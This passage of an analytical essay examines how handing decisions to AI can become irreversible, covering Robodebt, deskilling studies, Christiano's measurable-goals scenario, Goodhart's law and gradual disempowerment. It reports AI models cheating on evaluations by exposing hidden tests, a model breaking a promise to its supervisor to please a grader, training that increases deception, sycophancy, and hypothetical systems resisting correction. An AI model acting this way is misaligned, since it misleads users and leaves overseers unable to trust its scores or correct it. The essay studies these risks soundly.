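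Even a person at the end of the process might not have prevented the harm. Glenn describes an interim phase from July 2015 in which staff applied the planned approach by hand and investigated 100,000 discrepancies. The old check had protected recipients because officers had to look for evidence beyond the tax records and had the legal power to get it. Similarly, a hiring director who can read only the system's summaries has little evidence for correcting them.

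Institutional oversight also failed. Glenn, Australia's acting Ombudsman, criticised the scheme's letters, support and planning, but concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The government had already stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and had cancelled the debts based on it. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

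This gives reason to doubt that Green's approach would work automatically, although he wants public review before a system starts, which Robodebt never had. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended similar checks for systems in use: a body that audits automated decisions, a clear way for people to seek review, and published rules that independent experts can examine. Experts could have assessed Robodebt's rule quickly, and any recipient with a set of payslips could have tested it. But many of the people who complained to the Ombudsman had not realised that the system would average their income.

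## Why handed-over decisions are hard to take back

The Australian government stopped Robodebt a little over four years after the scheme began. A bank that automates its lending decisions also keeps the right to take them back. But it can use that right only if it still has people who can assess a loan, and automation gradually removes them.

### How a bank loses the way back

In the first few months, going back is easy because the loan officers still work at the bank and remember how to judge a business. Some hospitals have gone back at this stage. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial at her hospital of software that points out possible growths while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, so the unit stopped using the software.

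After a year or two, the officers are out of practice, because they approve the system's decisions and seldom make their own. Then they start to leave. Suppose the bank had 200 officers, loses 8% of them each year and hires no trainees. It has 87 left after ten years and 38 after twenty. If each remaining officer can train two recruits over three years, getting back to 200 takes about three years if the bank begins after ten years, about six if it begins after twenty, and about nine if it begins after thirty. This assumes that the remaining officers can still do the job well enough to teach it.

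The bank has also lost the work that trainees used to learn from. In a discussion of *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, his essay on lock-in, Clarke (2020) points out that human organisations are partly built around learning, since juniors earn more freedom as they gain skill. An organisation of AI systems may not need those junior jobs. If the bank automates small loans first, nobody gets the practice that would prepare them for large ones.

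Meanwhile, the bank rebuilds its procedures around the system. It stops visiting premises and collects only the information the system uses. An officer who took over the baker's file would find no notes about the shop or the housing estate nearby. Customers come to expect an answer within seconds, and the bank's budget no longer covers the branches where officers met them. To return to human decisions, the bank would have to rebuild a department while applicants wait.

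Clarke compares this kind of dependence to our dependence on electricity. He expects people would look for ways to modify the network and try to undermine the research if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. He thinks they would be unlikely to give electricity up, even if that were the best choice.

### Why people leave a bad system running

In 2019, Christiano described a scenario in which AI systems run much of the economy and pursue easily measured goals. He did not make it very clear why people would fail to correct the systems in time, so Clarke gives five reasons.

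People may delay taking decisions back from AI systems for three reasons. A bank that goes back to slower human lending loses customers to its rivals, so each bank waits for the others. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019. And people may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. The bank can show that defaults are down and approvals are faster, while critics can only say that the town seems to have fewer new shops than it should.

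The other two, dependence (including the loss of skill) and opposition from the AI systems themselves, explain how delay could become permanent. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist changes that would make it worse at achieving that goal. Clarke thinks narrow systems would resist only in small ways. For example, an AI police service that tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day might give better protection to people who do not complain. More general systems could divide their opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

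Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that dependence and opposition were also his main reasons for expecting lock-in. Opposition matters a great deal because without it, a society that has lost its skills can still relearn them if it is willing to spend the money and wait, so "irreversible" means very expensive. The bank's scoring system, for example, would not resist being replaced.

Shah also questioned one of Clarke's examples, the continued use of biased predictive policing software. If the choice were between less crime with a biased algorithm and more crime with biased officers, he was not sure people would choose the officers, even after careful thought. Clarke agreed, but added that people should also consider whether using the algorithm now would entrench it. By that reasoning, a small gain in accuracy that justifies a delegation the bank could reverse next year may be too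 small to justify one it could not reverse.

### Three historical cases

Clarke looks for the same mechanisms in history. Climate change shows the causes of delay well. Power companies that gave up fossil fuels would have lost out to competitors, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus about human emissions until the 1990s. Clarke acknowledges, though, that climate change is a poor example of lock-in through lost control. The damage is permanent because of how the climate works, and people can still change how they produce electricity.

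The adoption of farming is a better analogy for dependence. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder physical work and perhaps a poorer diet, though researchers dispute the evidence on diet. Farming communities outgrew hunter-gatherer communities and displaced them. After several generations, they had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably forgotten some of the skills. But unlike people who hand their decisions to AI systems, farmers still decided what to plant and when.

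Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy, and Shah agrees. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British for goods such as guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade, even though the sales weakened the Māori as a whole. Trade also made them richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future.

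This is the only one of the three cases in which people lost influence to another party, and it involved competition, ambiguity and opposition. But the British wanted the land and could plan how to get it. The analogy therefore fits AI systems with their own aims, or owners who use AI against everyone else. It is little help in understanding a bank whose staff have merely forgotten how to make lending decisions.

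Clarke says these precedents are far from decisive evidence and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms did not lead to lock-in. He chose the three cases because the mechanisms operated in them, so they show that lock-in can happen but not how often it does.

### The colonoscopy studies

Dependence is easier to test than opposition, because researchers can measure how well people do a job after they have worked with AI. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. Zhou explains in her summary that in late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that detects growths during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

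The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the summary does not make clear whether patients in the second were chosen at random to be examined without AI. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. However, one difference between the patients makes the result look stronger, because the second period had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The detection rate should therefore have risen slightly if nothing else had changed. But the study included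 only 19 doctors, and they found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

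| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, which would make handed-over decisions easier to take back.

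But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also did not help these doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been reluctant to use it properly. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. Those who had started with high detection rates improved. The study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may simply get better over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal to investigate.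 That seems right, because the later studies contradict a general claim that AI makes doctors worse, but none of them repeats the Polish design.

Even a temporary loss could make going back harder. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. Suppose AI adds 8 points when doctors use it and costs 6 points when they do not. If they use it in a share *p* of examinations, the average change is:

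change = 8 × *p* − 6 × (1 − *p*)

The hospital does better with AI than without it once it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations, and does best by using it in all of them. The numbers come from different studies, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how a loss of skill caused by AI can give a hospital a good reason to depend on AI more.

### Skills that nobody learns

The doctors in these studies already knew how to do colonoscopies, but a society could also lose a skill because new people never learn it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with the ordinary version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127%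 better in practice, and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

Professionals can have the same problem. Software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. But in another experiment, people who had access to an assistant did better on a later test without it, and most of the gains were among those who had asked it to explain concepts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that, for logic puzzles, how much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

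Most of these experiments are short, and Fan says they do not justify claims about whole populations. Companies that can observe millions of users see what people produce with AI, but not what they could do without it. So a country could be losing a skill while its statistics showed only that work was improving.

People may also stop learning a job before AI can do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a bank expects to automate lending in five years, it has little reason to start a three-year training scheme, and a student who expects the same has little reason to apply. Because both expected automation, there are few young loan officers when the five years are up, and the bank has to automate even if the system is worse than it had hoped.

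Falling US enrolment in computer science is a possible example. In spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% lower at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*. That autumn, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) listed uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the causes of changing enrolment.

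Graduate programmes in the subject have shrunk too, but that is poor evidence. KQED, a public broadcaster, linked a fall in graduate numbers to federal policies that disrupted student visas, and The EDU Ledger also mentions limits on federal graduate loans. The decline extends well beyond computing, as Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. The number of new full-time graduate students across science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025.

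The undergraduate decline in computer science is more telling, because total undergraduate enrolment was rising that spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), from the Clearinghouse's Research Center, reports that total undergraduate enrolment was 0.6% higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Students were still going to university but choosing other subjects. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told KQED that AI was part of the reason for the shift away from computer science.

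Still, enrolment figures cannot show whether students are avoiding a subject because graduates cannot find jobs now or because they expect the work to be automated. Only the second reason would make it anticipatory disinvestment. Many students also seem to be learning something else useful. The National Student Clearinghouse said that in autumn 2025 students were moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related courses rather than leaving science and technology. The fall in enrolment also followed years of rapid growth, so there may be no shortage of programmers for a long time.

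Using an economic model, *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) shows how schools could mistakenly use AI to teach more of the skills whose value it is about to reduce. A student who drops such a subject may be making a sensible choice. But society may need some people with the skill as a reserve, and no student has much reason to spend four years learning it for that purpose.

### Handing over personal decisions

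Individuals also delegate decisions, often without pressure from an employer or competitor. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic. They used AI to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them without permission.

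A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone might ask Claude whether their partner is a bad person and accept its answer, or send a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

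Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings, so the rise may not mean that Claude's effect on people got worse.

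The study cannot show lasting harm, such as people becoming worse at making decisions alone, because it examined each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over months. In some conversations, users regretted having sent messages written by Claude, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users regretted or disowned their actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because most people would not return to the same conversation to report a bad result.

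Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People who regret a message can write the next one themselves, but those who are pleased with a false belief have no reason to take their decisions back.

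### Skills nobody misses, and skills kept by practice

Losing a skill is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowerment when people who have satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars.

A traveller can tell whether satellite navigation has worked without knowing anything about stars, because she knows whether she has arrived. A bank cannot check its loan refusals so easily. To find out whether the system is turning away good bakeries, the bank needs people who can recognise a good bakery, and it has stopped training them. So losing a skill matters most when people need that skill to check the machine that replaced it.

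Institutions can also deliberately preserve a skill. Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline flight, yet US rules require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators, including when their airspeed readings are unreliable. The rules apply to every airline, so none can save money by skipping the practice. A regulator could require loan officers to decide some applications before they see the system's answer. Banks could test loan officers on old loans whose outcomes are known.

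Practising without AI may preserve a skill only if the practice includes tests that reveal mistakes. Polish doctors who had begun using AI still did some colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. In a simulator, an instructor sees at once when a pilot handles an emergency badly, but a doctor who misses a growth usually does not find out.

Airlines already put two pilots in every cockpit, so keeping them in practice costs little more than the simulator time. Most other industries would have to pay for the extra staff as well. A bank that kept 38 officers fully in practice could use them to check the system and train others, but they could not do the work of 200.

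## Systems that pursue what can be measured

A bank that cannot go back to human lending has little to regret if its system lends well. It has a lot to regret if the system pursues repayment within three years at the expense of everything else that lending is for. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a whole society in the second position. He thinks machine learning could lead there if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. (The essay's second part is about systems that seek influence for themselves.)

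### Bob's vote

Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone could try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that would lead him to choose her. Both methods suit any goal that people can measure easily and within a short time.

Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether her election would help to create the kind of society he wants. Nobody can run a thousand trials of her election to see which advice works best, so a helper has to understand why the advice is good.

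Christiano gives other such pairs. A police force can reduce reported crime or prevent crime, and an adviser can raise a client's wealth on paper or her real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because a computer can search through far more strategies than a person can, but only if it has a score to compare them by.

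Experiments on political persuasion fit the example of Bob. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A campaign that chose a model only by how many minds it changed would therefore choose a less accurate one.

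Christiano expects proxies to work at first but later stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. In his scenario, profit roughly measures how well companies serve their customers until the most profitable strategies are mostly manipulation, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Police systems reduce complaints, eventually by hiding failures and coercing the people who might complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, which is easiest to do by making the problems harder to see.

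For a while people notice such failures and choose better proxies. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company began to withdraw the update after three days. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes had weakened its main signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, but Christiano lists reported satisfaction among the goals that are easy to measure, and contrasts it with actually living a good life.

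As the economy becomes more complex, he argues, choosing better proxies becomes too hard for people. They hand that job to machines too, and the machines need a score for it. The bank might add an index of the town's prosperity to its system's goals, then need another system to check whether the index still measures prosperity. Eventually the systems together work against any large repair. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

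People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while. Christiano grants that informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### What a high score is worth

Some simple mathematics shows how far a proxy can mislead. Suppose each loan has a true value *v*, the good it does for the borrower and the town, but the bank sees only a score *u*, which is the true value plus an error *x*. Suppose also that value and error are independent, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. Then:

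expected true value = *u* × var(*v*) ÷ (var(*v*) + var(*x*))

Here var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. Suppose a loan scores 4 and the variance of true value is 1. The loan's expected true value is 2 if the error also has a variance of 1, but 0.4 if the error has a variance of 9.

A machine that searches through more options finds higher scores. The table compares an option at the cut-off for the best 1 in 1,000 with one at the cut-off for the best 1 in a million:

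| Variance of the error | Score, best 1 in 1,000 | Expected true value | Score, best 1 in a million | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |

In this model, the harder a bank searches, the more its scores overstate the true value of the loans it picks, but the loans still get better. For Christiano's story to hold, searching harder would have to lead to a worse result than this.

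Errors in the scores may be rare but enormous. Suppose the scores are perfect except that in one application in 1,000, a typing mistake adds an extra zero to the takings, which raises the score by 20. The borrowers' average true value is about 1.7 if the bank lends to the top tenth of applicants, and 2.4 if it lends only to the top hundredth. If it lends only to the top thousandth, every borrower was chosen because of a typing mistake, and the average falls to zero, the same as choosing at random.

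*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do. If such errors are independent of true value, and true value has sufficiently thinner tails, then raising the cut-off without limit brings the expected true value of what is selected back to the ordinary average. The paper also examines two reward models, which developers use to grade language models in training. Their scores did not appear heavy-tailed, which suggests that the errors were not either.

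*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that some systems could create heavy tails themselves. A social network's recommendation system changes the habits of the people whose behaviour it measures, and this feedback might produce extreme errors.

Independence is a generous assumption as well. Owners of failing businesses have the most reason to dress up their accounts, so large errors may go with low value. If value and error have a covariance *c*, the formula becomes:

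expected true value = *u* × (var(*v*) + *c*) ÷ (var(*v*) + var(*x*) + 2*c*)

With variances of 1 and 9 and a covariance of −1.5 (a correlation of −0.5), a loan that scores 4 has an expected true value of about −0.3, so the bank would do better to choose an applicant at random.

In at least one experiment, searching harder did make things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for what people really want and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one that an imitation scored highest. The true score, from the large model, rose at first and then fell, following this curve:

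true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, while *α* and *β* depend on the imitation. The true score peaks when *d* is *α* ÷ 2*β*. According to the formula, no improvement remains at twice that distance. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or another effect was involved.

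None of these formulas accounts for a system that manipulates the measurement. A police system that frightens people out of reporting crimes creates error in the crime figures, and the error grows as the system becomes more capable. Researchers discuss such failures as cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the mild version, in which the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, from adversarial and other versions that are harder to correct.

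### Models that play to the grader

AI models already manipulate measurements in training and testing. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model included code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer.

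METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, and suggests that training methods make a large difference.

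A model that exploits a faulty test may have learned only how to exploit that test. Christiano's argument would be stronger if training taught models to pursue high scores in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this general tendency in o3, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

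A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its developer when the grader and developer prefer the same thing. To tell these motives apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' code showed whose preference had more influence. Across four snapshots from a single training run, the grader's influence tended to grow, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

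The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
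| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one. An overseer who tested the models only under that condition would have concluded that training had made them more honest.

The snapshots had no safety training, so these figures are a poor guide to how a released model behaves. They also come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. *Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect the trend elsewhere: in its mathematical toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A plausible explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every test, whereas a trick for one test is useless on the next.

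A model's ordinary scores may not show that it has learned a hidden shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes controlled tests in which models learned such shortcuts, such as overstating how sure they were of an answer. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

Companies will also train models to win sales and votes, which are closer to Christiano's examples. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The models became more persuasive overall, but most of the harmful behaviours El and Zou checked for also became more common, even though the models had instructions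 to stay truthful.

The study's headline result is a 189% rise in disinformation on social media. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. With one training method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often (1.4% of the time, up from 0.9%) but won almost no extra customers, so the added deception can't have been a side effect of winning more customers there. The study shows that training for approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it, but it is weak evidence that markets in general reward deception.

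### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 LessWrong post, answers Christiano with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best option within a set of limits. He decided to plan his diet with it and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

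The post argues that people try a new tool on everything and stop using it where it solves the wrong problem. Computers, for example, did not make people forget about love or justice. The post also reports no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning. It questions why measurability should matter more than the technology's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge datasets or its poor handling of cause and effect.

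One reply to the post noted that Dantzig could check the proposed diet before he ate anything. A system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone checks its decisions, and its mistakes may be harder to notice than the vinegar in Dantzig's diet. Another commenter expected the other weaknesses to fade as the technology improved, but thought the problem of measurability was the most likely to remain. They also argued that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, so there is no real historical precedent. On that view, Dantzig's diet doesn't count against the argument, but nobody can test the full scenario until it is nearly too late to avoid it.

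The complaint about missing evidence is much weaker now than in 2019, at least for the behaviour of AI models. There is still little evidence that whole companies or police forces are changing in the way Christiano describes. The point about Dantzig has held up better. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model within three days, much as Dantzig struck out the vinegar. But ChatGPT users could see the flattery, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses to fund a bakery never learns of its mistake.

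### Whether human reasoning keeps up

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the pursuit of measurable goals is a separate danger. A police system that suppressed complaints for years, despite the efforts of journalists and angry citizens, would need to reason about as broadly as a person. A system that capable could presumably learn a vague goal from instructions, as people do. Ngo argues that if it learned the wrong goal and deceived everyone about it, the danger would be the familiar one of a powerful AI system with bad aims.

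Christiano replied that he had never meant simple systems. The systems in his story may understand exactly what they are doing, but their trainers do not. The trainers therefore choose between systems by trial and error, and can select only for results they can check.

Ngo answered that people can check a finished system far more thoroughly than they can grade each step of its training. Thousands of researchers might study its effects for years, and a system never trained on their judgements would have had no practice in fooling them. But even a thorough check measures what looks good to people, so a system that had learned to do whatever its assessors would rate highly could pass as easily as one that had learned to follow instructions.

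Christiano was unsure whether training would go wrong. He said he often argues to pessimists that developers who really try have at least a 25% or 50% chance of training systems that still pursue the intended goal in new situations, but he would tell optimists that the chance is no more than 50% or 75%.

Newer experiments support both views. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in fields outside their training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure, as Ngo would predict. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that had learned to please graders would also do well on tests of good behaviour. Their method could help to show whether these models learned beneficial traits or learned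 to please graders.

Ngo also thinks the pressure towards measurable goals is weak, because voters barely scrutinise laws, the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments regulate finance and healthcare heavily. He adds that millions of systems with different goals might mostly cancel each other out. Christiano answers that, even without fiercer competition, the people and firms that pursue measurable goals will succeed more often and control a growing share of resources if those goals become easier to achieve. How fast that happens depends on the size of their advantage, as it does for banks that automate, and neither Ngo nor Christiano estimates that advantage.

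The most hopeful objection is that AI will also strengthen human reasoning. Ngo expects it to improve search, translation and scientific tools, and to give economic policymakers better information. He points out that Google's search engine has greatly improved people's access to information, even though it mostly pursues easily measured goals. Christiano agrees that people could benefit enormously, but he worries that their share of influence over the future could shrink even as their abilities grow.

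Ngo replied that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano thought the cases differed because physical power serves any long-term goal equally well, while automated reasoning may serve some goals better than others.

Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether developers can make AI as good at helping Bob think as at winning his vote. The version of GPT-4 that gave mathematics students hints instead of solutions is a hopeful sign. But researchers could tell that it did no harm because the students sat an exam, and there is no comparable way to test whether Bob voted wisely.

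## How institutions could stop depending on people

Voting gives citizens some influence over their government. They have further influence because the government needs them to pay taxes, teach in its schools, run its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does much to keep institutions serving people, and that AI could gradually remove it.

### Six claims

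Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
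4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can make the loss in the others worse.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument is about institutional alignment, meaning how well an economy, culture or state produces what people want. An institution can lose this alignment even if every AI system involved does what its operator intends.

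Suppose a bank's directors decide to push expensive loans on pensioners. Customers can object by moving their accounts or voting for a party that promises to ban such loans. But the directors also need their loan officers to sell the loans. Some officers will do it half-heartedly, others will resign, and one may call a newspaper. Directors who expect this may drop the plan before any customer hears of it. If an AI system sells the loans, customers can still object, but the directors no longer have to persuade their staff.

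People easily overlook this second source of influence because it has always been there. Every country with elections and shops has also needed workers, so nobody knows how well voting and buying would work on their own. This also makes the argument hard to test.

People whose work is needed gain influence from it mainly when they can safely refuse to do it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, but those workers had almost no say over the plantations or the law.

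### The economy

People supply the economy with labour and with decisions about what to make. In return they get wages, and their spending steers production. Bakeries, for example, open where people buy bread. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, firms stop paying people for it, and people's spending has less influence on what is produced.

Suppose workers receive £60 of every £100 that a country produces, and AI reduces this to £15. Firms would then have less reason to make what workers want and more reason to make what other buyers want. These buyers would include shareholders, whose control might not last, and firms buying chips, electricity and data centres. If output also grew tenfold, workers would be richer, receiving £150 for every £60 they received before, but they would have much less say in what the economy makes.

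Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may be able to do the new tasks too. A firm can also copy an AI system in minutes, while training a loan officer takes years.

### States

Citizens supply their state with taxes, staff and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. Clerks can refuse to carry out an order they think is unlawful, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to obey.

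A government could replace its clerks with AI, its soldiers with autonomous weapons, and much of its income tax with taxes on the profits of AI companies. It might still hold elections, but if it ignored the results, it would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

A shortage of staff also limits what a government can do to people. Australia could pursue far more benefit recipients under Robodebt because an officer no longer had to handle every case.

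### Culture

People create songs, beliefs and customs, pass them on and live with the results, so they abandon some of the harmful ones. A fashionable diet loses followers when it makes them ill. This process is slow and unreliable. Chinese families, for example, bound their daughters' feet for centuries.

AI systems can now write songs and articles, choose who sees or hears them, and keep people company. If they also read and summarise one another's output, an idea can spread without any person finding it worth repeating. Which ideas survive then depends less on whether people benefit from them, or even like them.

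Culture could begin to drift before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. Such teams might outperform people working without AI, while producing work that reflects values their human members do not really hold. A newspaper could then publish articles under its journalists' names that no one on its staff quite believes.

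### How a loss spreads

People usually protect themselves from one institution by using another. Voters elect governments that regulate banks, journalists expose ministers, and customers boycott companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defences could weaken at the same time.

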